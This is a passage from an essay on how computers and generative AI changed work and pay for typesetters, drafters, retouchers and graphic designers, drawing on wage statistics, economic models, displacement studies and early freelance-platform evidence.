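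AI agents also struggle to judge how far to take an edit. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave them an image and a target version to match using professional editing software. When told which tools and exact settings to use, all but the smallest models completed at least 99 percent of tasks by writing commands, though most did far worse when they had to operate the software on screen. When told only which tools to use, the best model matched the target in 19 percent of tasks with commands and 33 percent on screen. Clients might have accepted some of the failures, since few have one exact result in mind. Better checking tools could also remove much of this weakness, since the best model's success rate with commands rose from 17 to 47 percent when the researchers told it the measured difference between the two images.

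For now, generative editing does much of the work of reconstructing a background, and people decide whether the result is right. They also have to learn how to ask for a change and when to reject one. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), people who edit images valued AI for speed but were wary of losing control over the final result. One architect used AI for quick edits but worked manually on anything for final presentation.

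Some customers restrict these tools. In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. It warned that some features used AI in ways users might not notice, which could leave a label in the file identifying the photo as AI-generated. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) adds that Adobe's apps write these labels automatically after the use of certain generative tools, and that users cannot turn the labels off. Photographers and retouchers now need to know which tools trigger a label. But the rule protects the newspaper's credibility rather than retouchers' jobs, since the Times says it does not retouch its photos.

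### Why retouchers left few protests

Retouchers have no well-known equivalent of the New York newspaper strike or the Wapping dispute. Several features of the trade probably made collective action difficult, although the evidence that these features existed is stronger than the evidence that they prevented protests.

Many image editors work in small groups or alone. The Bangladeshi estimate implies an average of at most about 70 people per firm, and there were seven times as many freelancers as employees. O'Reilly's retoucher describes people redoing old advertisements to impress possible clients, and beginners accepting low pay to build a portfolio. We can strongly infer that this discouraged protest, because freelancers with different clients have no single employer to strike against and newcomers can easily undercut them. For nineteenth- and early twentieth-century studios, even the small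 size is partly a guess from photographs and descriptions.

Customers could also do more of the work themselves. The trade forecast *Printing 2000*, which Lewis quotes, said that clients were taking back design tasks they had once given to outside firms, and publishers did the same with colour. Generative tools now let people with no training edit their own pictures. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), participants typed 133 requests for changes to their own photos, and only 16 of the edits were unsuccessful. Most participants would probably never have hired a retoucher for these pictures, but a retoucher who refuses a simple job has little bargaining power if the customer can do it in a minute.

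Retouchers probably also had less control than typesetters over who entered their trade. Long apprenticeships limited the number of typesetters, while would-be retouchers could buy manuals, including a series billed as a "self-instructing library". Some retouchers must have trained for years in studios, but they had no obvious way to stop others from learning at home.

A union might not have changed much for retouchers by the 1990s. Film strippers had unions at two of the six firms, yet Lewis describes no strikes over the new computers. Lewis also found that printing unions were generally struggling to survive. Some retouchers may have refused work or agreed with each other not to cut prices, but small studios and freelancers were much less likely than a newspaper union to leave records of such actions.

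## Did graphic designers gain from taking over other trades' work?

For most of the twentieth century, graphic designers left typesetting, page assembly and retouching to other people. After 1984, computers let designers do much of that work themselves. Their numbers grew and they gained control over the finished page, but the typical designer's pay hardly rose after inflation.

### Planning the page

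Printers once planned their own pages. Brown notes that their work included editing, publishing and much of what people now call graphic design. As printing became more specialised, some American commercial artists began to make a living planning printed matter for others to produce. One of them, W. A. Dwiggins, was the first to call this "graphic design". Design Observer's *The Tension Between Graphic and Type Design* (2019) dates the term "graphic designer" to the early 1920s.

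This was Braverman's separation of conception from execution, with designers doing the planning. Some of them had doubts about it. The German typographer Jan Tschichold had promoted standardised machine typography in the 1920s, but by 1946 he was writing about how much worthwhile experience typesetters had lost to their machines.

After the Second World War, large American companies hired designers to give them a consistent public image. The president of a packaging company founded a design conference in Aspen, Colorado, that was called "Design as a Function of Management" for its first three years. In 1958 the sociologist C. Wright Mills described the designer more gloomily, as a "man in the middle" whose hopes of doing good work repeatedly conflicted with the employer's need for profit.

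Producing a page in the 1970s took several people. The designer drew a layout and marked the text with the typeface, size and column width. A typesetting firm sent back the text on strips of photographic paper, which a paste-up artist cut up and stuck to a board. Designers marked changes on the pasted-up pages and sent the pages back for the typesetters to redo, as the economist James Bessen (2016) explains in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*. Designers could make short headlines themselves by rubbing letters off a plastic sheet, but they depended on typesetters for long texts.

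### More control and more work

Page-layout software on the Macintosh showed designers the type in position and let them change it immediately. Bessen thinks this is why designers took over the work from typesetters, since revising a page on screen was easier than sending it out again. Bessen wrote one of the first desktop publishing programs, according to the website for his book *Learning by Doing*.

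The software also let designers work more "empirically", a word Brown takes from two writers of the time, by trying something and keeping it if it looked right. Before, they had needed an overall plan detailed enough for typesetters and other specialists to follow. The change was upgrading on both of Spenner's measures of skill, since designers' work covered a wider range of tasks and they had more say over how to do them. London compositors had felt demoted when they had to type at an ordinary keyboard, but designers used the same kind of keyboard to take on work that had belonged to other trades.

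However, designers inherited the less interesting parts of the compositor's job. They now had to check spelling, word breaks and spacing themselves or leave this to the software. Rudy VanderLans, who published the Californian design magazine Emigre, listed offset printing, bookkeeping, programming and French literary criticism among the things a designer could learn on the job. He meant this as encouragement, but it was a lot for one person to learn.

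Some of this extra work was probably unpaid. Clients could ask for another version without paying a typesetter to reset the page, much as CAD led engineers' clients to ask for late changes. There seem to be no good figures on whether this increased designers' hours. But typical hourly pay did not rise faster than prices, which suggests that employers did not pay more for the wider range of skills.

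The number of design jobs rose. In an article from about 2008, WhatTheyThink estimated that prepress trade shops, which included typesetting firms, had gone from 70,000 employees in 1987 to 25,000. Over the same period, graphic design firms grew from 52,000 employees to 73,000, and the number of freelance designers rose from about 4,000 to 90,000. In total, design gained about 107,000 workers while prepress lost 45,000.

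About four-fifths of the new design workers were freelancers, without a regular employer. The estimate for freelancers in 1987 may be too low, because graphic design did not yet have its own industry code and many designers called themselves illustrators. The totals also do not show how many prepress workers became designers, because a typesetter who lost a job in 1990 could be replaced in the totals by a new design graduate.

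### A quarrel over style

Many designers were curious about the Macintosh. In 1989 Emigre asked new users how the computer had affected their work. In their introduction, VanderLans and the type designer Zuzana Licko called digital technology "a great big unknown", according to an essay published by Emigre.

Students at Cranbrook Academy of Art, near Detroit, were reading literary theory and making pages with overlapping or broken-up text that readers had to puzzle out. Photographic typesetting had already made it possible to overlap and distort type, and the Macintosh made it much easier. Katherine McCoy, who ran the design programme, thought these pages invited readers to interpret them for themselves. The British typographer Robin Kinross replied in 1994 that a muddled page forces the designer's reading on everyone else.

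The design journalist Steven Heller attacked the new work in a 1993 essay, "Cult of the Ugly". He expected others to copy the style without understanding the reasons for it, and feared that this would undermine standards the profession had worked hard to establish. Andrew Blauvelt, a Cranbrook graduate, answered that Heller was defending the tastes of conventional designers as though they were natural laws. But Blauvelt also objected to imitators, and accused David Carson, a self-taught magazine designer who made the style popular, of taking ideas from places like Cranbrook.

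Professional designers also worried about people with no design training. *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz, 2017), an interview with a union typesetter, describes how desktop computers moved typesetting onto office workers' desks. Offices could now produce their own newsletters, often in so many typefaces that designers compared them to ransom notes. The software that had made it easy for designers to take work from typesetters also let clients do the simplest design jobs themselves.

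These arguments were mostly about taste and professional standing. Designers had little reason to fight the computer, since it gave them control over typesetting. They also showed little sympathy for the people who had lost that work. A 1997 essay in Emigre argued that many of the printers who had gone out of business deserved to, because their trade was conservative, protectionist and sexist. The history of London's compositors partly supports the charge of sexism, but many of the typesetters who lost their jobs were women in non-union shops.

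Brown reads the frantic styles and difficult theory of the 1990s as attempts to understand how work under capitalism was changing. Some designers were certainly frustrated with their jobs. Carson found an article about the singer Bryan Ferry so dull that he printed it all in a font made of symbols. It is harder to show that designers in general felt the same way, because Brown's evidence comes largely from magazines, graduate schools and well-known designers. Designers doing routine work, such as laying out supermarket leaflets, may never have heard of the quarrel.

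### Bessen on who got the raises

Bessen compared 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013. Employment grew faster in occupations where workers used computers more, and the average level of computer use was associated with about 1.7 percent more growth a year. But an occupation grew more slowly when workers in other occupations in the same industry used computers, as happened to typesetters when designers took over their work. With both effects included, the gain was only about 0.45 percent a year. These are associations, and employers may have bought more computers for some occupations because those occupations were already growing.

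Bessen also offers a simple model of how computers could widen pay gaps within an occupation. Suppose a designer's output is skill, s, multiplied by the efficiency of the tools, a. New software raises efficiency from a₀ to a₁, but learning it costs c. If p is the price of a unit of design work, learning the software pays when:

p × s × (a₁ − a₀) > c

More skilled designers gain more from learning new software, but learning it takes everyone the same effort, so the most skilled learn first. As they produce more, the price of design work falls, and learning may never become worthwhile for the others. Suppose one designer is 20 percent more skilled than another, and the software makes its users 50 percent more productive. If only the better designer learns it, the pay gap between them grows from 20 percent to 80 percent.

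Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, applies this reasoning to graphic designers. Most had worked in print. Then the internet created demand for web designers, and smartphones created demand for mobile app designers. Schools kept teaching mainly print, so people had to learn on the job. Employers were reluctant to pay for training that might soon be out of date or benefit a competitor, and designers hesitated to learn skills that another employer might not value. In an article reprinted by Mauldin (2014) in *Outside the Box*, Bessen gives the example of Flash, a program for web animation. Designers had needed Flash a few years earlier, but by 2014 they needed HTML5, a newer standard for web pages.

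According to Bessen, the best designers taught themselves and built reputations that employers could recognise. The top 10 percent earned six-figure salaries or high freelance rates, while the median designer's wage had stagnated for 30 years.

The economist Arnold Kling read the same evidence differently, arguing that rapid changes in skills separate talented designers from untalented ones. Bessen's model partly supports this view, since it assumes that more skilled people have more to gain from learning. Bessen wanted certificates for new skills so that ordinary designers could show employers what they had learned, but if Kling is right, certificates would help them much less.

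### What the wage figures show

Government surveys confirm one of Bessen's claims about designers' pay but not the other. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* and the Bureau's estimates for 2020 and 2023. One designer in ten earned more than the amount in the fourth column.

| May | Graphic designers employed | Median hourly pay | Top 10 percent earned over | Ratio to median |
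|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 178,530 | $18.46 | $32.53 | 1.76 |
| 2020 | 201,440 | $25.66 | $44.92 | 1.75 |
| 2023 | 212,720 | $28.32 | $48.29 | 1.71 |

Bessen was right about graphic designers' median pay. It was $62,960 a year in May 2025, according to Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles government figures. That is about 64 percent more than in 2005, but consumer prices rose by about as much. From 2015 to 2025, median pay fell by 1.2 percent after inflation.

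However, the pay gap between the top and the middle narrowed slightly between 2005 and 2023. It may have widened before 2005, since Bessen was describing a longer period. Bessen was probably also counting a wider range of designers. Even in 2020, a graphic designer could reach the top 10 percent with a salary of $93,440, below the six figures Bessen mentioned several years earlier.

The Bureau's 2020 and 2023 figures for graphic designers leave out web and digital interface designers, whom it counts as a separate occupation. Many of the people who learned the skills Bessen had in mind would therefore be missing from them. They also leave out the self-employed, including any freelancers charging the $90 to $100 an hour that Bessen described.

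### Print design and interface design

Graphic designers, as the Bureau defines them, mainly make things such as packaging, displays and logos. Interface designers plan how a website or app looks and how people move through it, then test whether it works. Unlike a poster, a web page has to work on different screens and respond to users' mistakes.

In May 2025, the median interface designer earned $104,000, 65 percent more than the median graphic designer, according to Adobe. People typically enter both occupations with a bachelor's degree and no more than a year's experience, so formal education does not explain the difference. That fits Bessen's argument that the valuable skills were new ones, many learned at work. But technology companies may also pay well for reasons that have little to do with a designer's skill.

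Creative Bloq's *The value of adding web skills to your armoury* reports that web developers already earned more than graphic designers in 2012, at $62,500 compared with $44,150. The difference is described in the article as just under 50 percent, but it is 42 percent. Web developers included people who mainly wrote code, so these figures cannot show exactly how much the premium for design has grown. The same problem affects Adobe's finding that interface designers' pay rose by 17.8 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2025, because the 2015 figure is for web developers.

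Even so, the separate occupations best explain why Bessen's widening gap is missing from the graphic designers' figures. Much of that gap probably opened up between people who stayed in print and people who moved to screens. Designers as a whole gained new opportunities, but those who kept doing the work they had trained for did not share in the higher pay.

The United States had 265,900 graphic designers in 2024, including the self-employed. Adobe reports that the government expects 271,500 by 2034, a rise of 2.1 percent, compared with 7 percent for interface designers. Most of the 20,000 openings expected each year for graphic designers would come from people leaving the occupation.

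The forecast already looks doubtful. The number of graphic designers in the employer survey fell 7.7 percent, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 in May 2025. This loss of 16,430 jobs is almost three times the ten-year gain in the forecast. The survey and the forecast come from different government programmes, and one year's change may partly reflect the survey's methods. Some designers may also have moved into interface jobs. But image generators were already in wide use by then, and in August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in the arts and design.

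### An open profession

Designers never controlled entry to their occupation the way compositors did. Employers usually want a degree and a portfolio, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Graphic Designers*, but people with a degree in another subject can usually qualify through technical training. More than 360 American colleges and other institutions have accredited art and design programmes. No union limits how many students they teach, and few designers belong to a union. According to MyFuture's *Graphic Designers*, 23 percent of graphic designers are self-employed.

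A portfolio also encourages a different kind of pride from an apprenticeship, because it shows what one person can do. An employer looking at a poster may not care which program the designer used. Designers who began with paste-up and later learned page-layout software, Flash and HTML5 could think of themselves as designers throughout. A Linotype operator's identity was tied much more closely to one machine and to the other people who ran it.

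This probably made new tools easier to accept, but it left designers to deal with their grievances alone. A story published in Emigre in 1995 gives an extreme example. The Dutch designer Felix Janssens had discovered a corrupt relationship between politicians and the newspaper he worked for. Publishing what he knew could have cost him his livelihood, so he tried to hint at it by choosing photographs and placing them side by side. The hints were so subtle that even a reader looking for them could hardly notice them.

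Designers may also have a reputation for adapting partly because those who didn't adapt left the trade. A paste-up artist who never learned the software would no longer be counted as a graphic designer in the statistics, and would be unlikely to appear in a magazine's survey of new Macintosh users.

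## Why did some trades come through better than others?

Computers gave graphic designers more work and more control, left drafting smaller but intact, and nearly ended typesetting as a separate trade. Retouchers kept much of their skill but found it harder to charge for. The table compares the four trades mainly as they adopted computers, but the latest job figures extend into the period of generative AI.

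| | Typesetting | Drafting | Retouching | Graphic design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Nearly gone as a separate trade; about 4,600 US desktop publishers in 2025 | Down 29 percent in the US from 2006 to 2025 | No reliable count | US employees up from 178,530 in 2005 to 212,720 in 2023, then down to 197,830 in 2025 |
| Pay | Fell relative to press operators' pay | Roughly kept pace with inflation from 2006 to 2025 | Newcomers accepted less; no wage series | Median roughly flat after inflation from 2005 to 2025 |
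| Control over the work | Mostly lost | Reduced, but by how much depended on the firm | Kept on difficult pictures; customers did more of the simple ones | Gained control of the finished page |
| Retraining | Short courses for newspaper printers with job guarantees | Some training by employers | Employers' courses for film strippers; freelancers paid their own way | Mostly self-taught |
| Identity | Strong and collective; faded as the old trade ended | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence; film strippers lost standing | Survived several changes of software |
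| Organised resistance | Strikes, limits on machines, lifetime job guarantees | Disputes over pay and shifts | None known on a large scale | None known on a large scale |

The retouching column has the weakest evidence, since much of it is about film strippers or a few individuals. The table also makes designers' transition look smoother than it was. The Type Directors Club cites Seybold's description of designers who refused to adapt to computers out of pride, fear or weariness.

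How well a trade came through seems to have depended more on how customers responded when the work became cheaper, and on who ended up doing it, than on the loss of old skills. Drafters and typesetters both gave up handwork that had taken years to learn, yet many more drafters still have jobs.

### When cheaper work means more jobs

Saving labour does not always reduce employment, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) gives a simple model of when the extra sales are enough to offset the labour saved. In the model, a machine reduces the labour in each unit to a fraction *a* of its former level, and competition makes the price fall in proportion. How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 2 percent.

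If elasticity stays constant, sales change by a factor of a^(−e). Employment is sales multiplied by the labour in each unit, so it changes by this factor:

a × a^(−e) = a^(1−e)

If the machine halves the labour, a is 0.5. Employment then falls to about 0.71 of its former level with an elasticity of 0.5, and grows to about 1.41 times its former level with an elasticity of 1.5. With an elasticity of 1, the extra sales make up for the saved labour and employment stays the same.

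Cotton cloth shows how large the extra demand can be. In nineteenth-century America, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but lower prices and rising incomes led people to buy a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Once most people had all the cloth they wanted, further price cuts did little to raise sales. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but 16,000 in 2011. Bessen argues that demand tends to respond less to price as a market fills up, so a trade can gain jobs from one machine and lose them to a later one.

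The formula assumes that wages, customers' incomes and the prices of competing products stay the same. It also assumes that labour is the only cost, which was far from true of typesetting. Suppose typesetting makes up a fifth of the cost of a newspaper. Halving the typesetting labour needed for each newspaper lowers its price by 10 percent, and with an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 17 percent. Typesetters would lose 41 percent of their jobs, whereas under the simple formula they would gain 41 percent.

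For the same reason, cheaper typesetting alone probably cannot explain why American printers' jobs recovered so quickly after the Linotype. The end of the depression must have helped.

The formula also assumes the same trade keeps doing the work, which stopped being true of typesetting once writers and designers could set type themselves.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on a job depends on whether a machine takes over its harder or easier tasks. Every job combines tasks that need special knowledge with others that almost anyone could do, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks the machine doesn't. If the machine takes the expert tasks, more people qualify for the job, so pay falls and employment rises. If it takes the inexpert tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment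 falls.

The two economists illustrate this with American clerks. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the harder problems. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost expert tasks like working out prices and kept simpler ones like counting and stocking goods. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

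To see whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations. They used a language model to match tasks described in different words, so they could tell which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They then scored each task by its vocabulary, counting a word as expert if it is uncommon and belongs mainly to one field. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually appears in economics, but "pernicious" doesn't because, though rare, it appears in many subjects.

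Expertise scores are measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much occupations differ from each other. Occupations whose score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade had just under 2 percent higher pay and about 5 percent lower employment. By contrast, occupations whose task list grew by 10 percent had about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more employment.

Changes in expertise alone accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in pay growth across occupations and less than 3 percent in job growth. The vocabulary of task descriptions is also an imperfect guide to skill. Executives' tasks score low because the descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", and a retoucher's judgement about where a shadow should fall could easily score low for the same reason.

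Routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, made up about two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared. Autor and Thompson found that automating them raises the skill of some jobs but not others. Pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the expert part of the job and rose where they had been supporting work. Proofreaders, for example, lost simple routines such as placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, so their average expertise rose.

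When Autor and Thompson used routine tasks to predict employment, they found the expected effect only after leaving out four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators. They explain that their model assumes every job contains some simple tasks that machines cannot do. That assumption makes the model least reliable for trades like typesetting, in which nearly all the work moved to machines or other people.

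Small photocomposition shops fit the theory well because software took over compositors' expert tasks and employers hired typists at low pay. The same technology did not have those effects at large New York newspapers, where union contracts protected printers' wages and kept out new typesetters. The theory cannot explain what happened to typesetters after desktop publishing arrived, when the trade lost both its expert tasks and most of its jobs.

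Drafters only partly fit this pattern. CAD mostly took over lettering, redrawing and copying, which should have reduced the number of drafters and raised their pay. Their numbers did fall, but their pay only kept pace with inflation between 2006 and 2025. Most drafters had switched to CAD before 2006, so any earlier rise in pay would not appear in these figures.

Designers' pay is harder to explain. They took on many new tasks, which should have raised both employment and pay, but typical pay stayed flat. This may be because many of the new tasks needed little expertise once software did most of the work. For example, spacing a line of type had been skilled work for a compositor, but it became a small chore for a designer using a layout program. Autor and Thompson found that adding tasks that need little expertise lowers pay.

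Retouching fits better, although there are no wage figures to confirm it. Photoshop made the trade easier to enter, and newcomers accepted less money.

### Who gets the work, and how quickly

Machines have rarely eliminated a whole occupation. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Much more often, some of the work moved to another occupation. The country had fewer telephone operators but more receptionists, for example.

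In BU Law's *Automation Doesn't Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020), Bessen recalls that many typesetters learned computer skills and became desktop publishers. Autor and Thompson are less optimistic about such moves in general. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they argue that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose old expertise has lost its value, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. The two views are compatible, but nobody has counted the typesetters who became desktop publishers, and those jobs did not last long.

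Drafters had longer to adjust because their occupation declined over decades. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) lists them among the American occupations that declined sharply between 1984 and 2016, so the growth in aircraft and car companies during the 1980s did not last. American drafters held about 200,900 jobs in 2019, according to official figures quoted in Athens Technical College's *Drafting Technology*. The pace of decline was therefore about the same before and after 2019, and slow enough for employers to manage mainly by hiring fewer newcomers.

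A slow decline should be easier for older workers, who may be able to retire before it reaches them. In the United States, routine jobs fell from more than half of all jobs in 1979 to roughly a third about four decades later. The Center for Retirement Research's *Older Workers Ride Out Computer Age* reports that the fall was about as large for workers over 50 as for everyone else. This is reassuring about older workers as a group, but the figures do not track individuals, so a 58-year-old who lost a routine job and retired early would drop out of them.

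A trade's control over who could enter it affected who bore the losses. *Technological Change and the Division of Labor*, the study of meatcutters, defines skill as a combination of technical competence, scarcity and high status. New York's newspaper printers stayed scarce for a while after computers made much of their competence unnecessary, but this encouraged publishers to buy out the union's control and stop hiring. Designers could not keep competitors out, but they needed no one's permission to move into typesetters' work.

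### What a declining occupation costs its workers

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that many economic models of automation assume people who lose work find other jobs without difficulty. Edin and colleagues tested this assumption by following Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. Their main sample was aged 25 to 36 in 1985, with most of their careers ahead of them.

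The researchers used American handbooks to identify occupations that had lost at least a quarter of their jobs since the mid-1980s, then matched them to Swedish ones. Using American declines let them compare occupations with official forecasts from the time and allow for changes that people could have expected. They compared workers in these occupations with others of the same age, sex, education, income and region. In military records, which covered some of the men, the two groups also had similar scores for reasoning and for traits such as coping with stress.

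Workers in the declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over the 28 years than similar workers elsewhere, a loss of about 17 months' average pay. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned only about 2 percent less, or about 7 months' pay. Many had moved to other occupations, and others had retired slightly early. Edin and colleagues think these estimates may exaggerate the harm, because technology probably raised the earnings of the workers used for comparison.

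The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost much more, between 8 and 11 percent, or two to three years' pay. The simplest economic theory predicts that the best workers would lose more, because an excellent typist may be only an average cashier. Edin and colleagues suggest that the best workers lost less because they found new jobs more quickly. The most skilled craft workers may therefore not lose the most money.

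Bessen and colleagues found modest average losses in the Netherlands too. According to BU Law, they studied about five million workers at nearly 36,500 companies between 2000 and 2016. Over the five years after a company invested heavily in automation, its workers lost an average of 11 percent of one year's earnings. Most workers who left did so gradually, not in a mass layoff. Unemployment, disability and welfare benefits together replaced only 13 percent of the loss.

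Neither study suggests that the typical worker faced ruin, but both average over people with very different experiences. The Dutch figures include workers whose own tasks may not have changed. The Swedish study covers a long period in which many people could move to growing occupations, and losses were still larger during recessions. If AI affected many occupations at once, moving would be harder. Earnings also don't measure what a printer lost by sitting idle on full pay.

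There is much less evidence on retraining. Edin and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Vikström and van den Berg as some evidence that Sweden's occupational programmes raise earnings. Time spent in retraining accounted for just under a tenth of the employment that workers in declining occupations lost, while unemployment accounted for about a third. Edin and colleagues also found similarly modest, though less certain, losses in the United States, which suggests that Swedish training was not the only reason workers coped.

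For the four trades, there is no good comparison between people who retrained and similar people who did not. Film strippers at some firms learned the new work, but one of those firms had picked the people it thought most likely to succeed. Retraining also helps only if there is a job at the end of it. New York newspapers taught printers to paste up pages, a skill that was itself about to become obsolete.

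### Five predictions about AI

The history of these trades supports the following predictions, some more strongly than others. Each is specific enough that evidence about AI could contradict it.

1. Where customers can use AI to do the work themselves, the amount of work will grow while the number of people paid to do it falls. This happened to typesetters after desktop publishing. Several years of growth in jobs for routine image editors, despite wide use of AI by their customers, would count against it.

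2. Pay will depend on which tasks AI takes over. If it does the hardest part of a job that still needs people, pay should fall and more newcomers should enter. If it does the easiest part, pay should rise and fewer should qualify. There is some early support for the second half. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey. After the launch of ChatGPT, wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks. If pay turns out to fall just as much in those jobs as in jobs that lose expert tasks, the prediction is wrong.

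3. Job guarantees will persuade current workers to accept AI, but not the people hoping to enter the trade, who will bear most of the cost. New York's printers voted overwhelmingly for such a bargain. Workers with secure guarantees who still went on strike to keep AI out would be evidence against this, as would normal hiring of beginners alongside the guarantees. Even without guarantees, employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds stable total employment but fewer young workers.

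4. Workers who keep their jobs will resent losing control over their work more than a small loss of pay. New York printers were unhappy on full wages, while Sydney's press operators adapted well to machines that still used their knowledge. This is the least certain of the five, because the draughtsmen at Warton fought over pay and many printers worried most about their jobs. A survey could test it by comparing workers who had lost control but no pay with workers who had lost pay but no control. If the second group were angrier, the prediction would fail.

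5. Organised resistance will come mainly from workers who can stop production or control hiring, even if others lose more. Newspaper printers could do both, while freelance retouchers could do neither. Freelancers without a strong union might still win enforceable limits on AI through lawsuits or public pressure. If they did so as often as well-organised employees, bargaining power at work would matter less than it did in the earlier trades.

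## What has generative AI done to work and pay in these trades?

Image generators reached a wide public in 2022, with the release of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in April and Midjourney in July. ChatGPT, which writes text, came out that November. To find the first effects, economists studied freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients hire people for short projects like a logo or a floor plan. Clients there can stop hiring designers from one week to the next, so losses should appear sooner than among salaried staff.

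### The first losses

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used the public work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who sold design, image editing and art with freelancers in other occupations. They left writers out of this comparison because ChatGPT affected them directly. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among designers:

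effect = (designers after − designers before) − (others after − others before)

This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slump in freelancing. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the image generators, which seems a fair assumption because their work had followed similar trends before the generators appeared. The results also held when the researchers compared designers with their own figures for the same months a year earlier.

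After April 2022, designers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the comparison group, though the true fall in earnings could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 9 percent. Writers' jobs and earnings fell by almost exactly the same amounts after the release of ChatGPT.

The figure for jobs may be too low. The average freelancer in the sample started a job only once every two or three months, so most months had no new job. The researchers used a formula that can handle zeros, but it does not give true percentages when the numbers are this small. They also report a simpler measure for writers, whose chance of getting at least one new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth of its earlier level.

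In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted the jobs that clients posted on a leading freelance platform and found much larger falls. Image generators reduced posts for image work by 17 percent. After ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to posts for work that relied more on manual skills.

Both studies can be right. Clients often post jobs without hiring anyone, so posts can fall much faster than the number of jobs freelancers get. The studies also used different comparison groups. Together they suggest that visual freelancers lost between a few percent and a sixth of their work early on. In the published version of their study, Demirci and colleagues add that the shortage of posts increased competition among freelancers.

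Hui and colleagues also studied only freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023. Anyone who had given up and closed their account by then is missing, which probably makes the losses look smaller than they were. But a designer who left Upwork for better clients elsewhere would look like someone who had lost work.

### Less work or lower pay?

The early losses seem to have come mainly from having less work, not from lower pay per job. Among writers who found work in a given month, the number of jobs fell by 4.7 percent and income by 5.1 percent, so pay per job hardly changed, although the income estimate is very uncertain. Designers' earnings fell by more than their number of jobs, which seems to show that each job paid less, but the results for designers are less detailed.

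Freelancers with the best records did not significantly cut their prices, which may have hurt them. Hui and colleagues found that high ratings and past success did not protect freelancers, and that those who had earned the most may have lost more than others. The researchers suggest that weaker freelancers may have gained more from using AI, or that clients with a cheap alternative became less willing to pay high prices.

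This differs from what happened in earlier trades. In Bessen's model of new software, the most skilled designers learn it first and pull ahead. In the Swedish study of declining occupations, the lowest-paid workers lost the most. However, the Swedish workers had 28 years to find other work, while the Upwork study covers the first year of image generators.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a later study of Upwork that found stronger signs of pressure on pay. In this working paper, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models.

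Clients also chose freelancers differently after ChatGPT was released. Siddiq and Zhang measured how well a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings predicted whether they were hired. The combined predictive power of these factors fell by about 7.8 percent, while the freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers, which can lower average pay for a kind of work even if no individual lowers their price.

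This partly fits Autor and Thompson's prediction that pay falls when a machine takes over the expert part of a job. They also expect more people to get work in that case, but demand on Upwork fell, possibly because clients began doing the work themselves, as office workers did with desktop publishing. The study is about exposure to language models, so it is weaker evidence for retouchers than for copywriters.

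The kind of work a freelancer sells may matter more than the freelancer's reputation. Stephany (2026) argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that people with commodified skills are struggling, while those with complex expertise are using AI to make their work more valuable. This can be consistent with the finding that top freelancers had no protection, because a rating records how pleased earlier clients were, not how complex the work was. Someone with hundreds of perfect reviews for simple logos still sells a fairly standard product, which makes deskilling easier, as it did in meatcutting.

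OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, is more encouraging. It found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in this result. Larger budgets also don't necessarily mean higher hourly pay, because a project that paid 30 percent more for 30 percent more hours would have the same hourly rate.

### What employment statistics miss

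In an article for Brookings, an American research institute, Hui and colleagues warn that conventional employment statistics may not reflect the early adoption of AI. The main American employer survey, for example, leaves out self-employed graphic designers.

Household surveys include freelancers, but they generally count anyone who did some paid work that week as employed. An illustrator whose commissions drop from five a month to two may therefore still count as employed. National figures also miss work that crosses borders. If a New York clothing company uses AI to remove backgrounds from its photos and stops sending them to Dhaka, American employment does not change.

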